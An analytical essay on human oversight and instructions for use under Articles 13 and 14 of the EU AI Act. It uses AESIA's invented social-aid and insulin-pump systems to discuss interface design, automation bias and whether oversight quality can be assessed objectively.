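# Human-machine interfaces under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and whether their quality can be assessed objectively

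## How the AI Act regulates high-risk systems

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires disclosure for others, such as deepfakes. It leaves most software unregulated and places its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk.

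Two of those obligations concern the people who work with such a system. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with the help of a suitable human-machine interface, meaning the displays, alerts, explanations and controls people use to follow the system and act on it. Article 13 requires instructions for use that the organisation running the system can understand. Neither article sets a measurable threshold. Whether anyone can assess an interface objectively is partly a scientific question, but it also matters who must assess it, when and against which text, which depends on the Act's structure.

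### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The first applies to systems that are products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or safety components of such products, if the law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. The second applies to systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Examples in the Commission's *AI Act* overview include exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring.

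The AI Act's requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, but apply to AI in Section B products, such as aircraft and cars, only through the sector's own legislation. The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B in 2026, so the Commission must now add matching requirements for AI in machinery to the machinery regulation.

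A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the provider's examples and marketing promote a high-risk use, the European Commission would treat the system as high-risk even if the terms of service exclude that use. A narrow exemption covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. A provider relying on it must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see that reasoning.

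### A benefits system and an insulin pump

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, explains the Act to companies using a few invented AI systems. Two of them, one from each annex, illustrate the rules.

The first system appears in AESIA's *Guia practica y ejemplos para entender el reglamento de IA* (2025) as a tool for public administrations that grant social aid to families. It takes in data about the household and the aid requested, predicts the family's short-term risk of social exclusion, and produces a payment range. It falls under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers public authorities' use of AI to decide who may receive public assistance. The second system is a smart insulin pump. It records the patient's blood sugar, activity, pulse and blood oxygen, predicts how these will change, calculates a dose, and sends alarms to the patient and the doctor. As a medical device, it falls under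 Annex I, Section A.

AESIA describes the human role inconsistently. In its general guide, the pump delivers insulin automatically, and the aid system determines whether a family qualifies, leaving only the exact amount within the range to be set. In AESIA's *Guia vigilancia humana* (2025), the companion guide on human oversight, a person approves every proposal. A public official reviews each aid application and confirms the amount against the family's economic and social circumstances. A doctor checks each proposed dose against the patient's blood values and validates or adjusts it before the patient loads the pump and takes the insulin. AESIA's reasons are that a wrong dose could harm the patient immediately, while an aid decision seriously affects a family and is not urgent.

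The approval version is more useful for studying interfaces because an identifiable person has to make a decision at a screen. It is also less realistic, at least for the pump, because automated pumps on the market adjust delivery every few minutes and no doctor could approve each change. AESIA's guidance is not binding, and AESIA warns readers not to treat the examples as specifications for a real system.

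### Provider, deployer and overseer

The Act assigns duties by role. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. The overseer is the natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight. For the insulin pump, these are the manufacturer, the hospital and the doctor. For the aid system, they are typically a software company, the public administration and the official who confirms the amounts, though an administration that built the tool for itself would be both provider and deployer. The patient uses the pump every day but is not its overseer, and the families are only affected by the aid system's results.

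A deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. An administration that buys a general document-analysis tool and uses it to rank aid applications may therefore become responsible for the tool's design.

Interfaces are difficult to judge because the provider designs the screens and writes the instructions, but the deployer chooses the people who will use them. Article 26 obliges deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment weakened the Act's more general duty on AI literacy, in Article 4. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support it, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any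 individual". A provider therefore has no legal assurance about how much a given overseer will know about AI in general, and has to decide what knowledge the interface and instructions will require.

### Requirements in the law, detail in the standards

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for every high-risk system. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The legislators wrote them as essential requirements, a long-standing technique of EU product law. The law states the result to be achieved, and the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work out the technical detail at the Commission's request.

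A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that proves compliance another way has to argue from the text of the law alone. If standards fail to appear, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption. Because Article 14 is so general, a concrete test or threshold is most likely to appear in a standard.

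Providers have few standards to follow so far. The implementation timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. The first standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management, which is a duty under Article 17 and concerns how the provider's organisation runs. It does not directly address what an overseer sees on a screen. The other standards, including the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, were still in development.

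### Who checks a system before sale

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. The Act provides two routes for this assessment.

Under internal control, the provider checks the system itself, and no outsider needs to examine it. The provider verifies its quality management system, assesses the technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that the design process matched the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. On the other route, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a public authority, examines the quality management system and the documentation and decides whether to issue a certificate.

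Providers assess almost all Annex III systems themselves, through a procedure called internal control. Biometric systems are the only Annex III category for which the European Union currently provides notified bodies, and even their providers may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards. For recruitment tools, credit scoring and the Spanish aid system, the company that designed the interface also decides whether it allows effective oversight.

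Products under Annex I, Section A follow the assessment procedure of their own sector, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. A notified body under medical-device law will therefore assess the insulin pump, checking compliance with Article 14 as well as the usual device requirements. Notified bodies that already work in such sectors may assess the AI requirements if they have been found independent and competent, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

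Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards throughout. For products containing high-risk AI, the European Union kept that option only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. While those standards are missing, the option is largely unavailable in practice.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt rules that limit individual AI Act requirements for products where a Section A product law already gives equivalent protection. Article 14 is one of the provisions it may limit. Medical-device law has its own usability requirements, so the pump's manufacturer might have to meet those instead of parts of Article 14, but it is too early to tell.

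### What happens after sale

Once a system is in use, the provider must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities supervise the provider and can demand documents, inspect premises, obtain samples, order corrections and, if necessary, force a system off the market. They usually start with the technical documentation, which must give them the information they need to assess compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the same documentation through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it.

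The Commission's AI Office does this job instead for some systems. It supervises systems developed by the same company, or group of companies, as the general-purpose model they are built on. This rule has exceptions, including AI in Annex I products. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a company built the aid system on its own large language model, the AI Office would supervise the company, while the national authority would still supervise the administration using the system.

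This later check matters more for the aid system than for the insulin pump. A notified body will have looked at the pump before any patient wears it. The market surveillance authority may be the first outsider with legal powers to examine the aid system's interface, and by then officials will have been using it to confirm amounts for some time.

### The postponement

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

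The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators thought that keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs without good cause. Businesses had made the same argument. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026), an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that more than 110 European companies were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause. The new dates are fixed, however, and will not move automatically if the standards are delayed further.

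A provider that lawfully put the first unit of a model on sale before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An aid system that a Spanish region introduces in early 2027 could therefore run for more than three years before Article 14 applies to anyone involved with it.

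### The missing guidelines

The Commission must issue two sets of guidelines for providers that are easy to confuse. The guidelines on classification help a provider decide whether its system is high-risk. They were due on 2 February 2026, and the Commission released a draft on 19 May. Comments were open until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a month later than first reported.

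The compliance guidelines are meant to explain how to meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, including human oversight, and the duties of deployers. The European Commission promised them only for "the future" in its May draft, and there is no sign that it had published them by early December 2026. The amended Act sets no date for them. It sets a date of 1 August 2027 for separate guidance on combining the AI Act with product legislation, which will help the pump's manufacturer more than the maker of the aid system. Even once published, the compliance guidelines are unlikely to settle what Article 14 means, because Commission guidelines do not bind the courts and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. A company designing an overseer's screen today therefore has to start with the wording of Article 14.

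## What Article 14 asks of the interface

Article 14 begins with a general requirement that providers design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Act defines neither "human-machine interface tools" nor "effectively", and the 2026 amendments did not clarify them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as at 27 July 2026, marks no change to any of the five paragraphs.

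Article 14(1) makes the interface part of what the law regulates, so a system with accurate predictions and an unusable screen does not comply. People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, so logs that only help an auditor months later are not enough. "Appropriate" presumably means appropriate for effective oversight, because the paragraph names no other purpose.

Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. An overseer therefore deals largely with errors that good data and accuracy testing did not remove. Many of these will be in unusual cases, where an interface that works well for typical cases may be of little help.

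Paragraph 2 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* prints alongside the text, includes uses outside the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions for the Spanish aid system tell officials to review each file, an official who confirms forty amounts in a morning without opening a file is arguably misusing the system in a foreseeable way, a risk the provider ignores if it designs only for conscientious officials.

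### Risk, autonomy and context

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), contained no such rule. Parliament proposed one in its June 2023 amendments.

Anyone who argues that interface quality depends on context can therefore cite the Act. But an assessor can still compare the interface with the provider's risk analysis, which Article 9 requires. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), how much oversight is appropriate and proportionate depends in particular on the findings of the risk management process. If the pump manufacturer's analysis lists a faulty glucose sensor, an assessor can ask where the doctor's screen would show that fault.

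AESIA (2025) divides autonomy into levels. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises it and can reverse the result. AESIA generally recommends approval of each action for high-risk systems, because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. The deployer picks the level, and the provider builds the controls it requires.

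*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on types of human involvement in AI, gives a reason to doubt that approval is enough. It defines an overseer as someone who can step in without taking part in every decision. A person who approves every case does take part in every decision, and may do so without overseeing the system. The paper concludes that a supervisor who can really monitor the system may protect people better than someone who approves each case perfunctorily.

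This affects what the provider has to put on the screen. A display that shows one family at a time lets the official correct that family's amount, but nobody using it would notice that the system had been proposing low amounts for single parents all month. In AESIA's example, officials approve each case but should also see how well the system has predicted the social exclusion that later occurred, and how consistently it treats similar families. An aid system probably needs to show both individual cases and these overall patterns, even if the law only mentions "tools" in general.

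Under paragraph 3, the provider builds some of these measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. It therefore cannot leave oversight entirely to the deployer. For the aid system, the provider might build in a warning about incomplete household data and tell the administration to limit how many files each official handles per day.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist, which includes whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible. A limit on files is not feasible in an office with half the staff it needs, so an interface that is safe only with such a limit would be inadequate there. The deployer may also ignore the measure. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act imposes only minimal obligations on deployers to implement what providers specify.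 This is a reason to prefer built-in measures, although paragraph 3 does not rank the two types.

### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Apart from a stop control, it prescribes no particular screen element, so the provider has to work out which design will enable overseers to do them.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor its operation for anomalies. The official needs to know that the aid system predicts a family's short-term risk of social exclusion, not how much money the family will need next year. The screen should also show which household data the prediction used and which were missing. For the pump, AESIA describes a physical fault that corrupts the blood readings and leads the system to propose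 a wrong dose. A doctor cannot detect the fault from the dose alone, but might if the screen also shows the readings, their times and a warning about an implausible jump. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) rightly criticises paragraph 4 for mentioning the system's output but never its input, as the pump example shows.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Overseers must "remain aware" of it, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on, as both Spanish systems do. The word "remain" suggests that a single warning at first login is not enough. AESIA recommends training and a forced-error mode, which shows staff deliberate mistakes in a test environment.

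The everyday interface can also help. People who see a system's answer first tend to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The interface can make people spend some time thinking about a case before they decide, or it can withhold the output until they have formed their own view. For example, the aid system could ask the official for a provisional amount before showing its range. Forced thinking time seems to reduce the effect only partly, though, and it makes users less willing to accept the system. It also slows the work, and the administration probably bought the system to save time.

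Point (c) requires that overseers can correctly interpret the output. AESIA suggests moving from general information to detail, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which show what would have had to be different for the result to change. An official looking at a range of €400 to €600 must first know whether it expresses the system's uncertainty or the limits within which the official may legally choose. Similarly, a doctor needs to know whether a proposed dose already allows for the patient's next meal.

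Providers must take into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". A provider with an opaque model may cite this phrase to excuse poor explanations, while an authority may cite it to ask why the provider ignored an available tool. Adding an explanation also may not improve oversight. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists the idea that explainable AI does so as an assumption to examine.

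Point (d) covers not using the system in a particular case, and disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. The aid system therefore needs a way to process an application without a proposal, a field that accepts amounts outside the range, and a way to reopen a decision. The more automated version in AESIA's general guide seems to fail point (d), because the official could not override a refusal. For the pump, the override has to come before delivery, because insulin can't be removed from the patient afterwards.

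Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that appear on the screen but are useless, such as a stop button that does not work. They also warn that people who must file a report after each override may let errors pass if they expect to have trouble justifying themselves. An interface favours acceptance if accepting a proposal takes one click and rejecting it takes a form with six fields. Some record is still useful, and AESIA recommends that the system log both its proposal and the person's final decision.

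Overriding also lets an official account for circumstances missing from the system's data. *Better together*, a legal article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies empathy and sensitivity to context as one reason people want human oversight, and finds that the Act only partly puts such aspirations into practice. A free-text field for recording these circumstances would help a little.

Point (e), the most concrete, requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Parliament proposed the safe-state wording. It also wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks, but the final text does not include one.

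Cutting off all insulin can endanger a patient with type 1 diabetes within hours, so a safe halt for the pump is more likely to mean a return to a fixed background rate set by the doctor, with an alarm. For the aid system, a safe halt means that new proposals stop, officials process applications by hand, and families who already receive money continue to receive it. AESIA recommends an immediate deactivation mechanism at every level of autonomy and a plan to keep the underlying service running.

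*Regulating AI Agents* objects that paragraph 4 naively assumes overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. The objection is serious for AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, but much less so for the aid system, which waits for an official after each proposal.

### The two-person check

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so many of the obvious uses may be exempt.

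An interface can enforce most of this by requiring two logins, blocking any action until both people have confirmed the match, and recording who did so and when. It is less clear whether the second person may see the first person's verdict. The Council added the word "separately" in 2022 to make the check effective, which suggests that each person should judge the match independently. The Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, is less strict. One of the two may be the person operating the system, the check should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and automatic log entries for each verification could be sufficient.

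The requirement that two people verify an identification is the closest Article 14 comes to a numerical threshold. An auditor could check it from the logs in minutes, but the logs would also contain two entries if each person had only glanced at the face for three seconds.

### Does the provider owe a result or only the means?

Whether a provider must only give officials the means to understand the system or must ensure that they do understand it depends largely on the word "enabled" in paragraph 4. If the aid system's screens explain the payment range accurately and most officials still misunderstand it, the provider has probably complied under the first reading but has not under the second.

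The wording changed several times during the negotiations:

| Text | Who or what enables | Standard of understanding in point (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | The oversight measures "shall enable the individuals" | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" |
| Council compromise, January 2022 | The provider supplies the system so that people "are enabled" | "understand the capacities and limitations" |
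| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | As in the Council text | "sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| Final Act, 2024 | As in the Council text | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |

The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) explains that its changes to paragraph 4 were meant to clarify that the technical requirements fall on the provider and to keep those requirements from being "too excessive". The legislators also softened the monitoring duty. In the 2021 proposal, overseers had to monitor the system so that they could detect and address signs of anomalies "as soon as possible". The final text mentions detection only as an aim of monitoring.

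"Fully" was an unrealistic standard, since even the developers of a complex machine-learning model do not fully understand it. "Properly" and "relevant" set a lower standard that is easier to apply. Nobody could list everything that full understanding requires, but a provider can list the limitations that matter for the aid system's intended purpose and check whether officials understand them correctly.

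Other parts of the text also suggest that the provider has to supply only the means of oversight. Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they actually do so. The provider does not hire, train or supervise the overseers, and Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for choosing competent ones. Paragraph 5 requires measures that "ensure" a particular outcome, so the legislators could evidently have required a result elsewhere if they had wanted to. Recital 73 describes mechanisms to "guide and inform" overseers, which also sounds like a duty to supply means.

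The best argument for a duty of result is the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) reject the view that a provider is not responsible for whether overseers actually become aware of automation bias. They argue that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and that this standard would be meaningless if nobody had to assess whether the measures worked. Recital 73 offers some support, because it states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. This support is weak because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot create a duty of its own, and because a provider can hardly guarantee the competence of another organisation's staff.

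Two papers take a position between these and describe the requirement as a capability. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but does not require a human to be present. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise summarises most of paragraph 4 as things that oversight staff should be able to do.

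This seems the most natural meaning of "enabled". A provider is not at fault when one tired official ignores a clear warning, but if eight out of ten trained officials misread the payment range under the conditions the provider specified, it is hard to argue that the interface enabled them to interpret it correctly. The provider must supply adequate means, and the results real people achieve with them are the best evidence of whether they are adequate. A court could still decide otherwise, and no court will have had reason to rule on the question before the requirement applies.

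### What makes oversight effective

If effectiveness is the legal standard, it needs a definition. Sterz and colleagues, a team from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions a person must meet to reduce risk reliably.

Causal power means that the overseer can change something relevant in the system or in its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a university admissions tool it might be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation, though not everything, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve.

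Self-control means the person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone severely short of sleep may lack it, and so may someone whose task is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means the person wants to reduce the risks. A racist overseer of an admissions system might have the other three and use them to override high rankings for people of colour.

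The paper then examines which factors help or hinder each condition. It considers five features of technical design: options for intervening, the ability to adapt the system or its interface, an understandable system, interpretable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of outputs for review. Each contributes to causal power, epistemic access or both, but none contributes to self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on personal and workplace factors such as exhaustion, motivation and the design of the job. For example, a better interface will not resolve the conflicting roles of an official who has to catch unfair refusals while keeping the aid budget down.

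This division is probably too neat. The paper classes time pressure and independent thinking as features of the environment, but an interface can impose a countdown, or hide the system's proposal until the official has entered an amount. A screen that presents hundreds of nearly identical cases also makes it harder to stay attentive, which is a matter of self-control. Sterz and colleagues accept that their list is incomplete and that some of the links depend on context or need empirical research. A safer conclusion is that an interface largely determines causal power and epistemic access, and has some influence on the other two.

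Most of Article 14(4) fits the four conditions. Understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of epistemic access. Overriding and stopping the system require causal power and self-control. Awareness of automation bias involves epistemic access and self-control. The remaining condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent in the Act. The paper finds the list in paragraph 4 uneven because it is very specific about a stop button but vague about understanding the system's limitations.

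The four conditions do not supply the missing threshold. An overseer needs "sufficient" power and knowledge, and the paper leaves open how much is enough in a given context. The paper defends this vagueness by arguing that different situations need different levels of oversight. The conditions are more useful for working out why oversight failed. If an official missed a wrong amount because the screen hid the family's income, the official lacked epistemic access and the provider should fix the screen. If the official missed it at the end of a double shift, the deployer should review its working hours.

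The lack of a threshold also creates a legal risk for companies that follow a future standard. Sterz and colleagues note that standards create only a presumption of conformity, so in a dispute a court would still have to examine whether the design achieves effective oversight. They doubt that Article 14(4) gives the standards bodies enough guidance to write standards that would survive that review.

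### The duty concerning automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Point (b) names only automation bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why. Parliament had proposed a separate duty for providers to ensure that overseers were "specifically made aware of the risk of automation or confirmation bias". The final Act dropped both that duty and the reference to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

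Laux and Ruschemeier's first concern is that people can be aware of automation bias without avoiding it. An official can know all about the bias and still accept a wrong amount. A lighter workload, meanwhile, may reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it. A provider could read point (b) as a simple duty to notify and do no more than put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter interpretation, under which providers must take effective measures that make automation bias less likely. This fits the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, but it stretches the wording of point (b), which refers only to remaining aware.

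Stronger measures can also lead overseers to reject correct results, for example when a system constantly warns that its output may be wrong. These extra errors harm the deployer and may also harm the people affected, such as a family whose correct award an official has reduced. A good interface therefore has to help overseers tell right outputs from wrong ones, rather than make them more suspicious of all outputs.

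Another problem is that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly. The bias occurs among the deployer's staff, but only the provider has an explicit duty concerning it. According to the psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier review, its causes include interface design and the way the system presents information, which the provider controls. They also include workload, training, accountability and the social environment, which the deployer largely controls.

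Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must also raise awareness of automation bias to the extent that they control its causes. They call this interpretation plausible, but a deployer could reasonably dispute it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

Finally, a breach is hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias, since the official may have made an ordinary mistake. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions under experimental conditions, and recreating a workplace for a court case would be slow and expensive. Standardised tests might become available, but Laux and Ruschemeier are cautious about them. They point out that psychologists still debate how well the Implicit Association Test, a well-known test for unconscious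 bias, predicts behaviour. For now, they expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight. These experts might check what overseers were told about automation bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention.

Proof also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In an example from earlier research, the provider of a recruitment system considers the system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but the difference is one person and the deployer may reasonably consider the selection fair. EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context, may lead to yet another answer.

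The difficulty varies between systems. A patient's later blood sugar gives the doctor some evidence of whether a dose was right. An aid award may have no comparable measurement, because two competent officials can defend different amounts for the same family.

These objections are strong against attempts to prove automation bias after the event, in one workplace and about one decision, but weaker against testing an interface in advance. A tester who plants a clear error, such as an amount calculated from the wrong income, knows the right answer from the start and can observe many officials. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement empirically, though they expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. They propose that harmonised standards should at least refer to current research on how people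 interact with AI, perhaps through a checklist verified by psychologists. A checklist would be much cheaper, but a provider could tick every item without learning whether officials catch the errors.

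## What the instructions for use must convey

Article 14 lets a provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, who learns about them from the instructions for use. Article 13 governs those instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the online text as at 27 July 2026, marks no changes from the 2026 amendments.

Paragraph 1 requires the system itself to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Paragraph 2 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", and also relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Paragraph 3 lists what the instructions must contain.

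### Interpreting an output

An official who sees a proposed range of €400 to €600 may want to know what the range stands for, or why the system proposed it for this family. "Interpret" could cover either. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) distinguishes interpretability in the broader sense, which is understanding how the system works in general, from interpretability in the narrow sense, which is understanding why it produced a particular output.

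Schnurr believes that a good account of the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations will generally satisfy Article 13, and that only an analysis of a specific field can show whether explanations of individual outputs are necessary. This conclusion suits companies that sell complex models, and Amazon and Microsoft helped support the project behind the paper, but the reason for it is technical, as models simple enough for people to follow often predict less accurately.

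The Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), asks for more in its guide to transparency, where it expects the social aid system to explain each decision, partly through counterfactuals. For both this system and its other example, an insulin pump, it chooses decision trees and linear regressions and rules out neural networks, because the extra accuracy might not matter when predictions are as uncertain as those about social aid. That is a fair argument for the aid system, but AESIA gives no comparable one for the pump, where a slightly more accurate dose could matter a great deal.

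The wording gives Schnurr some support, since Article 13(3) requires information about a system's explanatory features only "where applicable". But even if Article 13 does not require explanations of individual outputs, Article 14 probably requires that the official be able to see at least which income figure the system used.

### The required contents

Paragraph 3 sets the minimum content of the instructions. Some of it is routine, such as the provider's contact details, the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance schedule. The instructions must also state the intended purpose, explain how to collect and read the logs where relevant, and list any changes the provider had planned at the time of the conformity assessment. A provider that intends to retrain the aid system every January would have to say so in the instructions.

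The accuracy item is more demanding, because the provider must state the level of accuracy that it has tested and that the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The same applies to robustness and cybersecurity. An accuracy figure means little without its metric, because "90% accurate" could mean that 90% of all the system's predictions were correct or that it identified 90% of the families who really were at risk.

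Invented figures for the aid system show how an average can mislead. Suppose the provider tests the system on 5,000 old applications from families, 1,350 of whom later fell into social exclusion. The system rated 129 of these 1,350 families as low risk, a miss rate of 9.6%. It missed 96 of the 1,200 two-parent families (8%) and 33 of the 150 single-parent families (22%). Instructions that give only the overall 9.6% are correct, but they conceal the system's main weakness, which is its high miss rate for single-parent families.

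Paragraph 3 also requires the instructions to describe how the system performs for the specific persons or groups on whom the deployer will use it, though only "when appropriate". The provider is the first to judge what is appropriate. For the aid system, leaving out the group figures would be hard to justify, because AESIA describes it as trained on data from previous decades and mainly from traditional families, and asks the provider to ensure equal treatment for single parents and same-sex couples.

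The instructions must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances in which proper use or foreseeable misuse of the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. AESIA gives the example of families with no income record, whom the aid system might exclude because it can't handle the missing value. An official who knows this can process those applications by hand. For misuse, AESIA gives the example of an administration that might be tempted to use the data on children in the household for something other than granting aid.

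Finally, the instructions must describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, including the technical features that help people interpret outputs. Article 26, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use the system in accordance with the instructions. If the provider writes a daily limit on files into the manual, the administration therefore becomes responsible for that limit. Adding a precaution takes the provider almost no effort, so providers have a reason to list every one they can think of, including some that no office could follow in practice.

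Schnurr suggests basing the format on model cards, short standardised documents in which many developers already describe a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limitations. A model card for the aid system would describe the model that predicts social exclusion but might omit the step that converts a risk level into an amount in euros. Schnurr would therefore add information about the whole system, as well as a consistent record of its risks.

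### Complete or concise

The adjectives in paragraph 2 are easy to accept one at a time. Together they pull in different directions, most obviously "concise" and "complete". Here is the weakness of the aid system as a conscientious provider might describe it in full, again with invented figures:

> The system predicts whether a family will fall into social exclusion within twelve months. A low risk rating reduces the payment range. We tested the system on 5,000 applications from 2019 to 2023. It wrongly gave a low rating to 8% of the two-parent families that later fell into exclusion (96 of 1,200) and to 22% of the single-parent families that did (33 of 150). The single-parent group is small, so its true rate probably lies between 16% and 29%. Most of the training data came from two-parent families. We did not test the system on families headed by grandparents. For single parents, compare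 the income on file with documents from the last six months before confirming an amount.

And here is a concise version:

> The system often rates the risk too low for single parents. Check their income yourself before you confirm an amount.

The short version gives the official an instruction, but "often" could mean 5% or 50%. An administration could not use it to compare two products or to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of public bodies before they first use such a system. That assessment has to draw on the provider's information about risks. The short version also omits that the system was not tested on grandparents, so an official may assume that it works normally for them. Some officials might also begin to distrust every rating for a single parent, including the high ones, which the test gave no reason to doubt.

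The long version includes all of this but takes more than a hundred words to describe one limitation. The instruction to the official comes last, where a busy reader is least likely to reach it. The 22% is also easy to misread as the system's error rate for all single-parent families, when it covers only those that later fell into exclusion.

Even the long version lacks the number that an official looking at a low rating would find most useful, which is how often low ratings are wrong. If the system gave 330 single-parent families a low rating in the test, 33 of those ratings were wrong, or one in ten. The provider could add this, but the text would again become more complete and less concise.

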